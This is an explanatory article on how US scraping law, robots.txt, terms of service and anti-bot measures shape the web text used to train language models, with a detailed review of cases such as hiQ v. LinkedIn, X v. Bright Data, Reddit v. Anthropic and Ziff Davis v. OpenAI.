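# How Scraping Law Affects the Text AI Models Learn From, and What That Does to Their Knowledge and Values

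## How does text on the web end up shaping what a model knows and does?

Scraping is the automated copying of content from web pages, mostly by programs called crawlers. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get much of their models' training text this way. No single American statute governs scraping. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists copyright law, contract law, computer-misuse law and some older common-law claims among the means a site owner may try against a scraper. Owners long tolerated crawlers because search engines sent them visitors in return. Language models have strained that arrangement, and Chang and He (2025) report in *The Liabilities of Robots.txt* that owners are increasingly telling crawlers to stay away.

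Whether such refusals change what a model knows or how it behaves depends on how a web page gets into the model.

### From a page to a model

A local newspaper might publish an article reporting that the town bridge opened in 1931 and arguing that the council should pay for its repair. When a crawler requests the page, the newspaper's server sends the code and the text, much as it would to a reader's browser. The crawler saves them, then follows the links on the page.

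Large developers run their own crawlers. Many developers also use Common Crawl, a non-profit founded in 2007 that crawls the web and gives the results away. Common Crawl's *Open Repository of Web Crawl Data* puts the collection at over 300 billion pages. Its *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the newest crawl holds 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts (a host is a site address such as news.example.com). That is a little over fifty pages per host on average, so even a site that welcomes the crawler may appear only in part. The archive keeps the server's full reply and, separately, the plain text extracted from it. For the June 2026 crawl, Common Crawl (2026) lists 82.68 tebibytes of compressed full replies and 5.69 tebibytes of plain text. The archive also stores the robots.txt files the crawler finds, which record what site owners were asking of crawlers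 at the time.

Before training on such an archive, developers strip out menus and advertisements, remove duplicates, sort pages by language and try to score quality. The rules can be crude. In 2019, Google researchers used Common Crawl to make C4, a corpus (the whole collection of text on which a model is trained). They kept only lines that ended in a punctuation mark and threw out every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. These rules would probably keep the bridge article but might remove an angry comment thread about the bridge.

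Pretraining, the first and largest training stage, comes next. The model reads the corpus in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The quantity to reduce is the loss, which for one token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. For a text of N tokens the loss is the average:

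L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token t | all tokens before t)

Suppose the model reaches "the bridge opened in" and gives "1931" a probability of 2%, for a loss of 3.9. If a small adjustment raises the probability to 3%, the loss falls to 3.5. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model that can complete many sentences correctly, including sentences that appear nowhere in the corpus.

Training on an article makes tiny changes to the model's parameters, which every other page changes too, rather than storing the article as a file. A model usually learns a date that appears on hundreds of pages and usually doesn't learn one that appears once. It can reproduce passages that recur often enough almost word for word, as The New York Times alleges of its own articles in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Losing one site therefore makes little difference to a model in most cases, but losing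 most sites of one kind, such as local newspapers, might matter.

A pretrained model continues text, so it does not reliably answer questions. Asked when a bridge opened, it may produce three more quiz questions. In the later stages of training, called post-training, developers use examples and feedback to make the model behave as an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps to a certain tone. Post-training gives developers a second, far more deliberate influence on behaviour, and only experiments can show how much of the influence of pretraining remains afterwards.

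### What a robots.txt file does

The usual way to refuse a crawler is a text file named robots.txt. Martijn Koster proposed the convention in 1994, when automated visitors had begun to burden web servers, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that writes voluntary technical standards for the internet, made it a formal standard in 2022. The newspaper's file, at the top level of its site, could read:

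```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /archive/
Allow: /archive/1931/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

Each "User-agent" line identifies a crawler by the name it gives itself. GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler for training text, and the owner uses "Disallow: /" to ask it to avoid every address on the site, since every address path begins with a slash. CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, and the owner asks it to avoid the archive except for the pages from 1931. An address such as /archive/1931/bridge matches both rules, but the standard gives priority to the longer match, so CCBot may copy it. The asterisk covers every crawler that the file does not name, and those may go anywhere except /drafts/.

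A crawler with its own group in this file ignores the asterisk group, so CCBot is allowed to copy the drafts, which the owner surely did not intend. A new crawler that the file doesn't name follows only the asterisk group, so it is allowed to copy nearly everything. Owners who want to refuse AI training have therefore had to keep a list of crawlers and add new ones as they appear.

A site's robots.txt file lists pages that crawlers are asked not to visit, but it can't block them. A crawler skips those pages only if its programmers wrote it to do so. Otherwise, it requests them and the server sends them. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization". It recommends real security, such as a password, for anything that needs it, and warns that listing a path in the file makes that path public. If the server answers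 a request for the file with a "not found" type of error, the crawler may access the whole site. If the server itself fails, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed. Whether an operator who ignores the file breaks any law is disputed.

*Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports figures from the monitoring firm ScalePost, which tracked more than fifty publisher properties. In thirty days, ScalePost counted roughly a billion requests from the crawlers of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, of which 0.15% were for robots.txt. This small share is no evidence that the crawlers skip the file. It amounts to 1.5 million fetches, or about a thousand a day for each of fifty sites, and the standard lets a crawler reuse its copy for 24 hours. The figure also does not measure whether the crawlers obey the file.

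### Terms, logins, bot tests and paid feeds

Site owners can also use terms of service and login walls. Terms of service are the contract that a website offers its visitors or account holders. They do not physically stop scraping, since the server sends the page even if the terms forbid it. An owner who objects must go to court and show, among other things, that the scraper accepted the terms. A login wall makes the server withhold the page until the visitor logs in. It often helps the owner legally as well, since people who open accounts commonly tick a box to accept the terms.

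An anti-bot test tries to tell people from programs. It may be a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for humans and hard for software, or a service from a company such as Cloudflare that inspects each request and turns away those that look automated. OpenAI's advice to advertisers treats robots.txt and bot protection as separate layers that its crawlers meet. Robots.txt relies on the crawler to stop itself, whereas bot protection uses someone else's software to block it. That software may belong to the site's content delivery network, a company that serves the pages from its own machines, and the site's owner may not know what the software does. Mohanadasan (2026), in *Common Crawl Published A Manual For Being Visible To AI*, warns owners that their network may be blocking CCBot without telling them.

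A data feed, or API (application programming interface), delivers a site's content directly to other people's programs. The site can charge for access, set conditions and cut off customers who break them. Reddit, for instance, opens its archive this way to AI companies that sign a licence. An API gives a site a commercial reason to block everyone who has not paid, though the API itself blocks nobody.

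### Training, search and retrieval

A developer can use a scraped page in three ways. In training, the text changes the model's parameters, and the effect lasts as long as the model does. In search indexing, the company records what the page is about so that it can list or link to it. In retrieval, the system fetches pages when a user asks a question and gives the model their text along with the question, without changing its parameters. A chatbot can therefore report a newspaper's story from this morning even if its model learned nothing from that newspaper, but it won't retain the story in the next conversation.

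Many of the lawsuits over AI and web content concern retrieval, so a judgment in one of them may not affect training. Site owners can also refuse one use and allow the other. OpenAI crawls with GPTBot for training and OAI-SearchBot for search, and a site can block either one, though if it allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. A third agent, ChatGPT-User, fetches pages when a user asks for them, and OpenAI says robots.txt rules "may not apply" to it because a person started the visit. OpenAI's earlier wording applied the rules to this agent too, but the company removed it in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*.

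Google groups these uses differently. A robots.txt name, Google-Extended, lets a site refuse both the training of Gemini models and "grounding", Google's word for retrieval that supports an answer. It does not cover AI Overviews or AI Mode, the AI-written answers inside Google Search (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Google-Extended*). Google began offering a separate opt-out for those in June 2026 (Southern, 2026, *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*). An opt-out here is any statement by an owner or rightholder, in robots.txt or another form, that refuses such a use of content. Owners do seem to care about the difference between training and search. Some 17% of the sites that use Cloudflare refuse AI training, and under 1% refuse search (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*).

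On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a common signal for training alone. Instead of a crawler's name, the owner writes the name of a use:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
```

This signal would spare owners the ever-growing list. Kelley, an Anthropic engineer, proposed it in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. It has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, thinks adoption by four such companies could make it a standard in practice. She objects that it has no equivalent for search, although an IETF working group already has a provisional definition of search. The group has also nearly agreed on what "AI training" means, but is still debating retrieval and related uses.

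The shared opt-out signal will not have the same effect at every company. At Google it will also keep a site out of Gemini's grounded answers, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that a group of rules addressed to all crawlers with an asterisk never counts as the new signal, so a site that disallows all crawlers this way has still not stated the shared preference. Microsoft plans to honour the signal from February 2027 and Google from early 2027; OpenAI and Anthropic have given no date.

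### Knowledge, dispositions and values

Describing what a refusal does to a model requires three terms. Knowledge is what a model can state or use correctly without looking it up, such as the year the bridge opened. A disposition is a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, such as admitting uncertainty, flattering the user, or following instructions that the model ought to question. Values here are dispositions that express preferences or moral and political views. For example, a model has a value in this sense if it leans towards public funding whenever users ask who should pay for bridges. This definition covers only behaviour and leaves open whether the model holds convictions as a person does.

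A model's knowledge and values are hard to separate. If a corpus lost most local newspapers but kept the web pages of construction firms, a model trained on it might favour the builders' side in every argument about bridges simply because its training data contained few of the other side's reasons. The user gets the same answer whether one calls this ignorance or bias.

### From a legal rule to a changed model

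Scraping law can shape models through a series of steps, any of which can fail. A legal rule leads owners to refuse scraping, their refusals remove text from the corpus, developers replace it with other text, and the resulting model knows different things or behaves differently.

Refusals to allow scraping can spread without any change in the law, because a website owner needs no legal right to edit robots.txt, and a content delivery network may refuse scrapers on the owner's behalf without being asked. The spread of refusals may therefore be due more to software that makes refusing easy than to court rulings.

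A refusal may remove nothing from the training data. In a paper for an IETF workshop, OpenAI observed that people quote, remix and repost content on sites its authors do not control, so robots.txt is an incomplete remedy. A copy of the bridge article may survive on a forum. Abu-Fadel reports a related objection to the common training signal from Paul Bannister of the media company Raptive, who says the four companies have not promised to avoid buying from third-party scrapers or using Common Crawl. A page may also sit in an archive from years before its owner refused. Presumably this is partly why American publishers demanded deletion as well as an end to crawling in the letter described in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026).

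Developers may be able to recover missing text by licensing it. If a newspaper refuses to let a developer scrape its pages, the developer can buy a licence to them, which leaves the corpus unchanged but more expensive. This is most likely when the owner is large enough to negotiate. If nobody licenses the rest, the loss will be uneven. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, cite research that more valuable content, most often human-made, is more likely to be held back. They write for two organisations that campaign for an open web, but one would expect this pattern if owners protect what is worth selling.

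Training on a different corpus may produce much the same model. The model may learn the same facts about bridges, for example, from thousands of other pages, and post-training may shift any tendencies it picks up from the substitute text back towards the behaviour the developer wants.

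## Can a website owner in the United States forbid the scraping of public pages?

A website owner can ask scrapers to stay away from a public page, meaning one that anyone can load without logging in, and can try to block them. It is harder to get an American court to enforce the request. Owners have sued under contract law, the federal law against hacking, and an old tort that protects physical property. Since 2024 scrapers have had a promising defence to the contract claims, that federal copyright law overrides them. Most of the important rulings come from federal courts in California, where many large platforms are based, and from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Courts elsewhere may disagree.

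### Hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed the access one has. People who suffer enough loss can also sue under it. Congress aimed the law at hackers, but read broadly, it could cover any crawler the owner has forbidden, since a "no bots" notice arguably withholds authorisation.

The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in Van Buren v. United States (2021). Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. His job gave him access to the database, but department policy forbade using it for private ends. The Court held that he had not broken the statute. According to Ropes & Gray's summary, a person exceeds authorised access by entering off-limits areas of a computer, such as restricted files or folders, but not by looking at permitted information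 for an improper purpose. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down. It left open whether a written policy can close the gate or only a technical barrier can.

The Ninth Circuit applied this test to scraping in hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022). hiQ, a small analytics firm, copied public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff might leave. LinkedIn told it to stop, and hiQ won an injunction that barred LinkedIn from blocking it. The appeals court upheld the injunction, reasoning that a public page has no gate. Because the case was at an early stage, the judges found only that hiQ had raised a serious question about whether the CFAA applied, but Ropes & Gray regards the CFAA holding as binding in the circuit. The CFAA can still cover pages behind a login. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), the same court held a company liable under the act for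 continuing to operate on Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop.

Amazon v. Perplexity, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 4 August 2026, depended on who was accessing Amazon's site. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional AI assistant. When a user asks the assistant to find a kettle on Amazon, for example, it takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity that it would not authorise such tools, and Perplexity declined to label the assistant in a way that would let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 and won a preliminary injunction in March 2026. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the district court thought it made no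 difference whether customers had let the assistant into their own accounts, because Amazon had not authorised it.

The appeals court lifted the injunction. The judges reasoned that only a person can break the statute, and that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The user's browser, not Perplexity's servers, exchanged data with Amazon, so the user accessed Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could make criminals of ordinary customers. The digital-rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, called the conclusion legally and technically right.

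This ruling does little to help a company that crawls the web for training text. Its crawler sends requests from its own machines, so the company itself is plainly accessing the sites and must rely on hiQ instead. Comet, however, sends images of pages behind a login to its developer's servers. A developer that kept such material for training might avoid CFAA liability by the same reasoning, although the court had no such facts before it. The judges ruled only on access under the CFAA and its California counterpart. As ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out, they did not decide whether Perplexity acted without authorisation or whether Amazon's losses reached the required $5,000, and the case continues in the district court. The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

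### Harm to the server

Trespass to chattels is the tort of interfering with someone's movable property, including servers, in a way that harms the property or the owner's use of it. In Intel v. Hamidi (2003), a former employee had sent thousands of critical emails to Intel's staff, and California's Supreme Court rejected the company's claim because the messages hadn't damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. Intel's real objection was to what the messages said. Site owners face a similar difficulty with scrapers, since they usually object to the later use of the text, which the tort doesn't cover.

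X Corp., which runs the social network formerly called Twitter, sued Bright Data, an Israeli company that sells scraped datasets and scraping tools. In May 2024 Judge William Alsup dismissed the trespass claim because X had not adequately alleged that the scraping impaired its servers. IP & Media Law Updates' *BLOCKBUSTER RULING* quotes his doubt that a scraper's requests are "inherently more burdensome" than those of a person with a browser. Bright Data had also disguised where its requests came from, which Alsup did not consider inherently deceptive. X then rewrote its complaint to allege that its servers were impaired, and Alsup let the claims about access go forward, according to Eric Goldman's blog's *Catching Up on the Heavyweight Scraping Battle Between X and Bright Data* (2025).

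Alleging impairment is easier than proving it. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025 for scraping its forums to train Claude. It also claims trespass and says the scraping reduced its server capacity. *Reddit Sues Anthropic, Says AI Company Exploited User Data* (Ghaffary, 2025) reports Reddit's figure of more than 100,000 attempts to access its data since July 2024. Over eleven months, that is about 300 a day, which is very little for a site of Reddit's size. Reddit may have evidence of a heavier load at other times, but on this number alone the trespass claim looks weak. A small site might do better, since a crawler can slow it down noticeably. But many crawlers together may cause a burden that none causes alone, and the owner has to sue them one at a time.

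### Contract by clicking and by browsing

A contract claim requires an agreement, but not damage to a machine. *Putting GenAI on Notice* (Atkinson, 2025) describes the usual ways websites try to obtain one. With clickwrap, the visitor ticks a box or presses a button to accept the terms. With sign-in wrap, the visitor accepts by doing something else, such as creating an account. With browsewrap, the site only links to its terms, often at the foot of the page, and treats continued browsing as agreement. Browsewrap is by far the most common and the hardest to enforce. Courts generally uphold it only if the visitor knew of the terms, or if the site displayed them so that a reasonable visitor would have looked into them.

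A crawler doesn't click to accept a site's terms or notice that they exist, but Atkinson argues that it often copies them along with the rest of the site, which gives its operator actual notice of any ban on scraping. However, nobody at the company may ever read that page, and a court might hesitate to treat storing a text as knowing what is in it. An owner can give the company notice more simply by writing to it. Levi, Epstein and Feirman, in *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case*, note that Judge Alsup accepted that browsewrap terms bind a visitor who actually knows them, and that he found Bright Data was well aware of X's terms.

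Even a valid contract may not cover the scraping. Meta sued Bright Data for scraping Facebook and Instagram and lost in January 2024. Bright Data had held accounts there, but it scraped while logged off, and the court held that this was not "use" of the platforms under Meta's terms. Meta also relied on a clause that kept some duties in force after an account closed, but the clause did not expressly mention scraping. Rub, in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, thinks a platform's lawyers would find this loss "troubling but not disastrous", since they can draft tighter terms. A login wall would be a stronger protection, but it would also hide the pages from casual readers and search engines.

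hiQ, despite its success in the Ninth Circuit, eventually lost on contract. Ropes & Gray report that in November 2022 the district court found that it had breached LinkedIn's User Agreement through its scraping and its use of fake profiles. In December the two sides agreed to a judgment in LinkedIn's favour, with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction. The best-known American authority for scraping public pages therefore comes from a case that the scraper lost.

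### When copyright law overrides a contract

hiQ's defeat might suggest that a platform needs only well-drafted terms and proof that the scraper accepted them. But contract, trespass and unfair competition are all matters of state law, and state-law claims fail when they duplicate or obstruct federal copyright law. This rule is called preemption.

Section 301 of the Copyright Act deals with duplication. It defeats a state-law claim if two conditions hold:

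1. The material is of a kind that copyright covers, such as writing.
2. The right that the claim asserts is equivalent to one of a copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as the right to make copies.

A claim does not meet the second condition if it requires an "extra element", which is something that a copyright claim does not require and that changes the nature of the dispute. Suppose the newspaper with the bridge article sues a scraper for breaching its terms. If the terms only forbid visitors from copying articles, the newspaper is asserting much the same right that copyright already gives it. If they limit visitors to one request a second, the claim concerns the load on a server, which copyright gives the newspaper no right to control. A ban on scraping falls somewhere in between, because scraping involves both visiting a site and copying it.

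Courts also disagree about whether a promise is itself an extra element. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright because it binds only those who made it, while copyright binds everyone. In ML Genius v. Google (2022), the Second Circuit rejected a claim under a lyrics website's terms because it was too close to a copyright claim. Rub reports that the Ninth Circuit has tended towards the Seventh's view, which favours platforms.

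A state-law claim can also fail under conflict preemption, which applies if enforcing the claim would undermine the purposes of the federal law, whether or not the state and federal rights match. In the 2020 case In re Jackson, about a rapper's publicity rights, the Second Circuit considered how far the claim interfered with copyright policy, and then whether the state had a substantial interest in the claim separate from the interests copyright serves. Rub, who had urged courts to use this method, thinks it suits contracts better than section 301 does. A standard form that everyone must accept works almost like a property right, even though it is formally an agreement between two parties.

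### X Corp. v. Bright Data

X's terms prohibited scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without its written consent and required anyone who wanted its data to use its licensed tools. On 9 May 2024, Alsup dismissed X's claims about the copying and sale of posts because they conflicted with copyright law. He treated its claims about access to its servers separately, and those failed for lack of harm.

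Alsup saw three conflicts. Users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, and a non-exclusive licensee cannot use copyright law to stop others from copying. X was also trying to forbid copying that might be fair use, the defence that permits some copying without permission. Finally, the terms covered material that copyright leaves free to everyone, such as user names, likes and short comments. Alsup then looked for a state interest separate from copyright, such as users' privacy, but found that X was not pursuing privacy because, he wrote, it was content for others to copy its users' posts "so long as it gets paid".

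This reasoning is much harder for a platform to avoid than the ruling against Meta, because new wording won't rescue a contract whose purpose conflicts with federal law. Rub thinks the fair use point is central, and that critics could fairly object that Alsup nearly turned a defence into a right. If fair use is only a defence to a copyright claim, a person can presumably promise not to rely on it, just as people promise not to disclose facts they would otherwise be free to repeat. Alsup's answer depends partly on scale. He was dealing with standard terms imposed on hundreds of millions of people, and he suggested that a contract negotiated between two sophisticated companies might be treated differently.

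After the dismissal, Alsup allowed a new complaint in November 2024 but limited it to claims over access, and again held that copyright law preempted the scraping claims, according to MLex's *California federal judge limits X Corp. data-scraping case to claims over access* (2024). He also let X add a claim under the CFAA without deciding whether it was sound. In April 2025 he allowed Bright Data to pursue antitrust claims against X. No final judgment appears to have followed, and the Ninth Circuit has not ruled on his preemption reasoning.

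### Reddit v. Anthropic

Reddit's dispute with Anthropic looks very similar, since both platforms host posts that their users own, forbid scraping in their terms, and sell access to the data. Reddit brought five claims under California law: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with its contracts, and unfair competition. It did not claim copyright infringement. That claim would have been awkward because Reddit does not own the posts, and it might have allowed Anthropic to raise a fair use defence.

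Anthropic moved the case from San Francisco's Superior Court to a federal court in July 2025. It argued that Reddit was really suing over copying, and that only federal courts may hear copyright claims. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* quotes Anthropic as calling the state-law claims "mere labels" that could not change the real subject of the suit. Reddit replied that each claim contained an element beyond those of a copyright claim.

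Judge Trina Thompson agreed with Reddit and sent all five of its claims back to the state court in an order she signed on 28 March 2026. She accepted that Reddit's content was likely of a kind that copyright covers, so the first condition of section 301 favoured Anthropic. But she found that every claim involved something more than copying. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) lists the additional elements she identified: limits on the method and purpose of access, technical trespass and impaired servers, interference with privacy promises Reddit had made to its users, and false statements by Anthropic.

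Thompson's order decides only which court hears the case, but she went further than that required. She wrote, for example, that Anthropic and Reddit were "contractually bound by Reddit's User Agreement", though no trial had settled the point. She relied on Reddit's allegations, which Anthropic had not yet had to answer on the merits. At the hearing on 24 March, Anthropic's lawyer described the contract as "an allegation of a bargain". The rules on moving cases also helped Reddit, because a federal judge must send a case back to state court if there is any doubt that it belongs in federal court.

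The two rulings therefore conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Alsup dismissed X's claims even while assuming that its factual allegations were true, whereas Thompson needed only enough doubt to send the case back. They also applied different tests. A federal defence ordinarily isn't enough to move a case to federal court, so Anthropic had to show that Reddit's claims were equivalent to copyright claims under section 301. The conflict argument that won for Bright Data is such a defence, and Anthropic could still raise it in the state court.

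In June 2026 Anthropic filed a demurrer to Reddit's complaint, a motion arguing that the complaint fails in law even if everything in it is true. Anthropic argues that copyright law preempts Reddit's claims, both expressly and through conflict, because Reddit is asserting rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with" those protected by copyright (MLex, *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues*, 2026). It also argues that Reddit has not alleged enough facts. Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on 12 August (Daily Journal, *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing*, 2026). Miller (2026), in *Reddit, Anthropic clash over whether copyright law bars Calif. scraping suit*, reports that he seemed receptive to Reddit's privacy argument but gave no sign of how he would rule. He does not appear to have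 ruled yet.

Much may depend on what a ban on scraping forbids. At the March hearing, Anthropic's lawyer agreed with Thompson that Reddit's agreement lets bots onto the site but forbids scraping. In Reddit's view, that ban is a condition of entry, and breaking it is a wrong that copyright law doesn't cover. But if a bot may load a page and may not scrape it, the agreement seems to forbid something much like keeping a copy, which copyright regulates. The second reading seems more natural for a page that anybody may open. It is harder to reconcile with the limits on a bot's purpose and with Reddit's allegations about false statements and its users' privacy.

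Reddit has a related problem with damages. The obvious measure of its loss is the licence fee that Anthropic did not pay, but a claim for an unpaid copying fee resembles a copyright claim. Harm to its servers is clearly distinct from copyright but, on the figures so far, probably small. Two of the kinds of claim that Thompson sent back, unjust enrichment and unfair competition, have already failed in Reddit's suit against SerpApi and Perplexity, where a New York federal judge held them preempted (Mealey's, *Judge*, 2026).

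### Information monopolies and users' privacy

The technical tests reflect a disagreement about who should control text that a platform publishes but did not write. In hiQ, the Ninth Circuit warned that letting companies like LinkedIn decide freely who may collect such data could create "information monopolies that would disserve the public interest". Alsup quoted this warning in X v. Bright Data. In a comment on McCarthy's account of the Perplexity case, the law professor Eric Goldman grants that server operators need some power to exclude people, at least to fend off attacks, but he expects them to claim more power than they need.

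The worry is reasonable where text has no substitute. Many sites may report when a bridge opened, but the arguments people had about it on a forum usually exist only there. A platform that can forbid all copying can sell access to those arguments to the developers who pay most and refuse everyone else, including researchers. It may also have its own model to promote. Bloomberg Law's *X Must Face AI Antitrust Lawsuit From Israeli Data Scraper* (2025) reports Bright Data's allegation that X changed its data practices partly to help xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Alsup found the allegations plausible enough for the case to proceed, but did not find that X has a monopoly. Mike Masnick's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025), a Techdirt article about the SerpApi suit, makes the broader complaint that companies are trying to "wall off the open internet and set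 up toll booths".

Reddit replies that it has obligations to the people who wrote the posts. Its complaint accuses Anthropic of training on users' personal data "without ever requesting their consent" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Reddit also says that its paying licensees must remove posts that users delete, while scrapers have no such duty. Someone who wrote about an illness and later deleted the post has a privacy interest in its removal, separate from any interest in selling copies. Alsup looked for this sort of separate interest in X's case and did not find it. Individual users are unlikely to sue an AI company over a few comments, so if the platform can't enforce deletion, perhaps nobody will.

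There are good reasons to doubt how far privacy justifies Reddit's ban on scraping. LinkedIn also appealed to its users' privacy, but the Ninth Circuit gave the argument little weight, partly because the users had chosen to make their profiles public and partly because LinkedIn's own products undercut it. Reddit's paid deals with AI companies expose it to the same objection. Its ban also covers posts whose authors would be happy for anyone to copy them. Requiring scrapers to honour deletions would fit the privacy interest much better than banning scraping. One test of Reddit's motive is whether it would admit a scraper that honoured every deletion but paid nothing.

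Deletion also protects users less than it seems to. A licensee that promises to honor deletions can remove a post from its stored corpus, but not from a model already trained on it, so the promise mainly protects users before training and in later models. A scraper working from an old copy offers even less protection.

Privacy seems a good reason to enforce specific promises about users' data, but a poor reason to enforce a complete ban on copying public posts. If courts accept it as a reason for the complete ban, other platforms could add similar promises to their terms, and X v. Bright Data would then protect scrapers only against platforms that had not done so. Rub noticed this loophole in 2024, though he thought it was small.

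Unlike Reddit, a newspaper usually owns or controls the copyright in its articles. Levi and colleagues think Alsup might have ruled differently if X had owned the posts, since a copyright owner has the right to exclude others. But an owner can already sue for infringement, so a contract mainly adds a way around fair use and a claim to the facts in its articles. Copyright law gives nobody control over facts, such as the year the bridge opened, and Alsup's objection to contracts that take such material out of the public domain would apply to the newspaper's terms as much as to X's.

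## Does robots.txt have legal force, and do anti-bot systems?

A newspaper that owns its articles can also try suing under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 American law that forbids people to break through technical barriers around copyrighted works. Because it is federal law, the preemption rule that defeated X's contract claims doesn't apply to it. Site owners have lost when the supposed barrier was a robots.txt file and have mostly done better when it was software that stops crawlers. Nearly all the rulings so far are on motions to dismiss, where the judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so they don't settle how any of these systems works.

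### Access controls and copy controls

Congress feared that copyright owners would keep films, music and books off the internet unless the law protected them from mass piracy, so it set penalties for breaking the digital locks on their works. The central rule is that nobody may "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. A measure counts as an access control if people must apply information, a process or a treatment, "with the authority of the copyright owner", to reach the work. Passwords are one example, and the encryption on film DVDs, which only licensed players can decrypt, is another. Circumventing means decrypting the work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the measure, without the owner's authority.

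A copy control lets people reach the work but hinders them from copying it, as when a music service plays a song and offers no way to save it. The law treats the two kinds of measure differently, as the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* explains:

| | Breaking the measure | Supplying tools to break it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Illegal under 1201(a)(1) | Illegal under 1201(a)(2) |
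| Copy control | Section 1201 has no rule against it | Illegal under 1201(b) |

A developer that defeats a copy control for its own use therefore doesn't violate section 1201, though it may still infringe copyright. Nvidia, which YouTube creators have sued over training data, argues that this gap leaves the public room for fair use, according to Law360's *Ted Entertainment, Inc. et al v. Nvidia Corporation*.

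Lawyers have long disagreed about whether fair use excuses breaking an access control as well as copying. Those who think it doesn't argue that section 1201(a) concerns the breaking itself, whatever copying follows. Congress also wrote specific exemptions into the statute, for security testing among other things, and has the Library of Congress add temporary ones every three years, which suggests that it did not mean to rely on fair use. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), about software for decrypting DVDs, the Second Circuit held that fair use gives nobody a right to copy by the best available method, noting that a critic could still point a camera at the screen.

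The argument for allowing a fair use defence is that without one, a copyright owner can cancel fair use by adding a lock. The Federal Circuit moved in this direction in Chamberlain v. Skylink (2004), in which a maker of garage-door openers sued the maker of a universal remote. The court required a reasonable relationship between the circumvention and a right that copyright protects, which lawyers call an infringement nexus. The Ninth Circuit rejected that requirement in MDY v. Blizzard (2010), a case about a program that played World of Warcraft for its owner, but left open whether fair use could be a defence. Most suits against AI companies are in the Second and Ninth Circuits, so a developer can't count on fair use to defeat a section 1201 claim.

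### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable, CNET and PCMag, alleged that OpenAI's crawler GPTBot kept copying its sites after their robots.txt files disallowed it, and that this violated section 1201(a). Judge Sidney Stein, of the federal court in Manhattan, dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025. According to Barry Sookman's blog, which quotes the ruling at length, it was the first in AI copyright litigation to decide whether ignoring robots.txt violates that section.

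Stein compared a robots.txt file to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. The statute covers only measures that require a visitor to apply some information or process to get in, and robots.txt doesn't require that of a crawler. A DVD drive needs the right key to unscramble a disc, but a crawler can get a whole article without ever looking at robots.txt. Stein also held that OpenAI had not circumvented anything, because at most it had disregarded an instruction.

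Ziff Davis asked to amend its complaint to allege that reputable operators build their crawlers to obey robots.txt by default, that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to rely on the file, and that OpenAI then reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it after employees found that compliance hindered their work. Three days after the first ruling, Stein refused the amendment as futile. He reasoned that even on this account, the file affects a crawler only if the crawler's maker has chosen to obey it. He seems right about the statute. A request does not become an access control even if nearly every crawler customarily obeys it. If OpenAI did invite owners to rely on the file and then ignored it, that looks more like breaking a promise than circumventing an access control.

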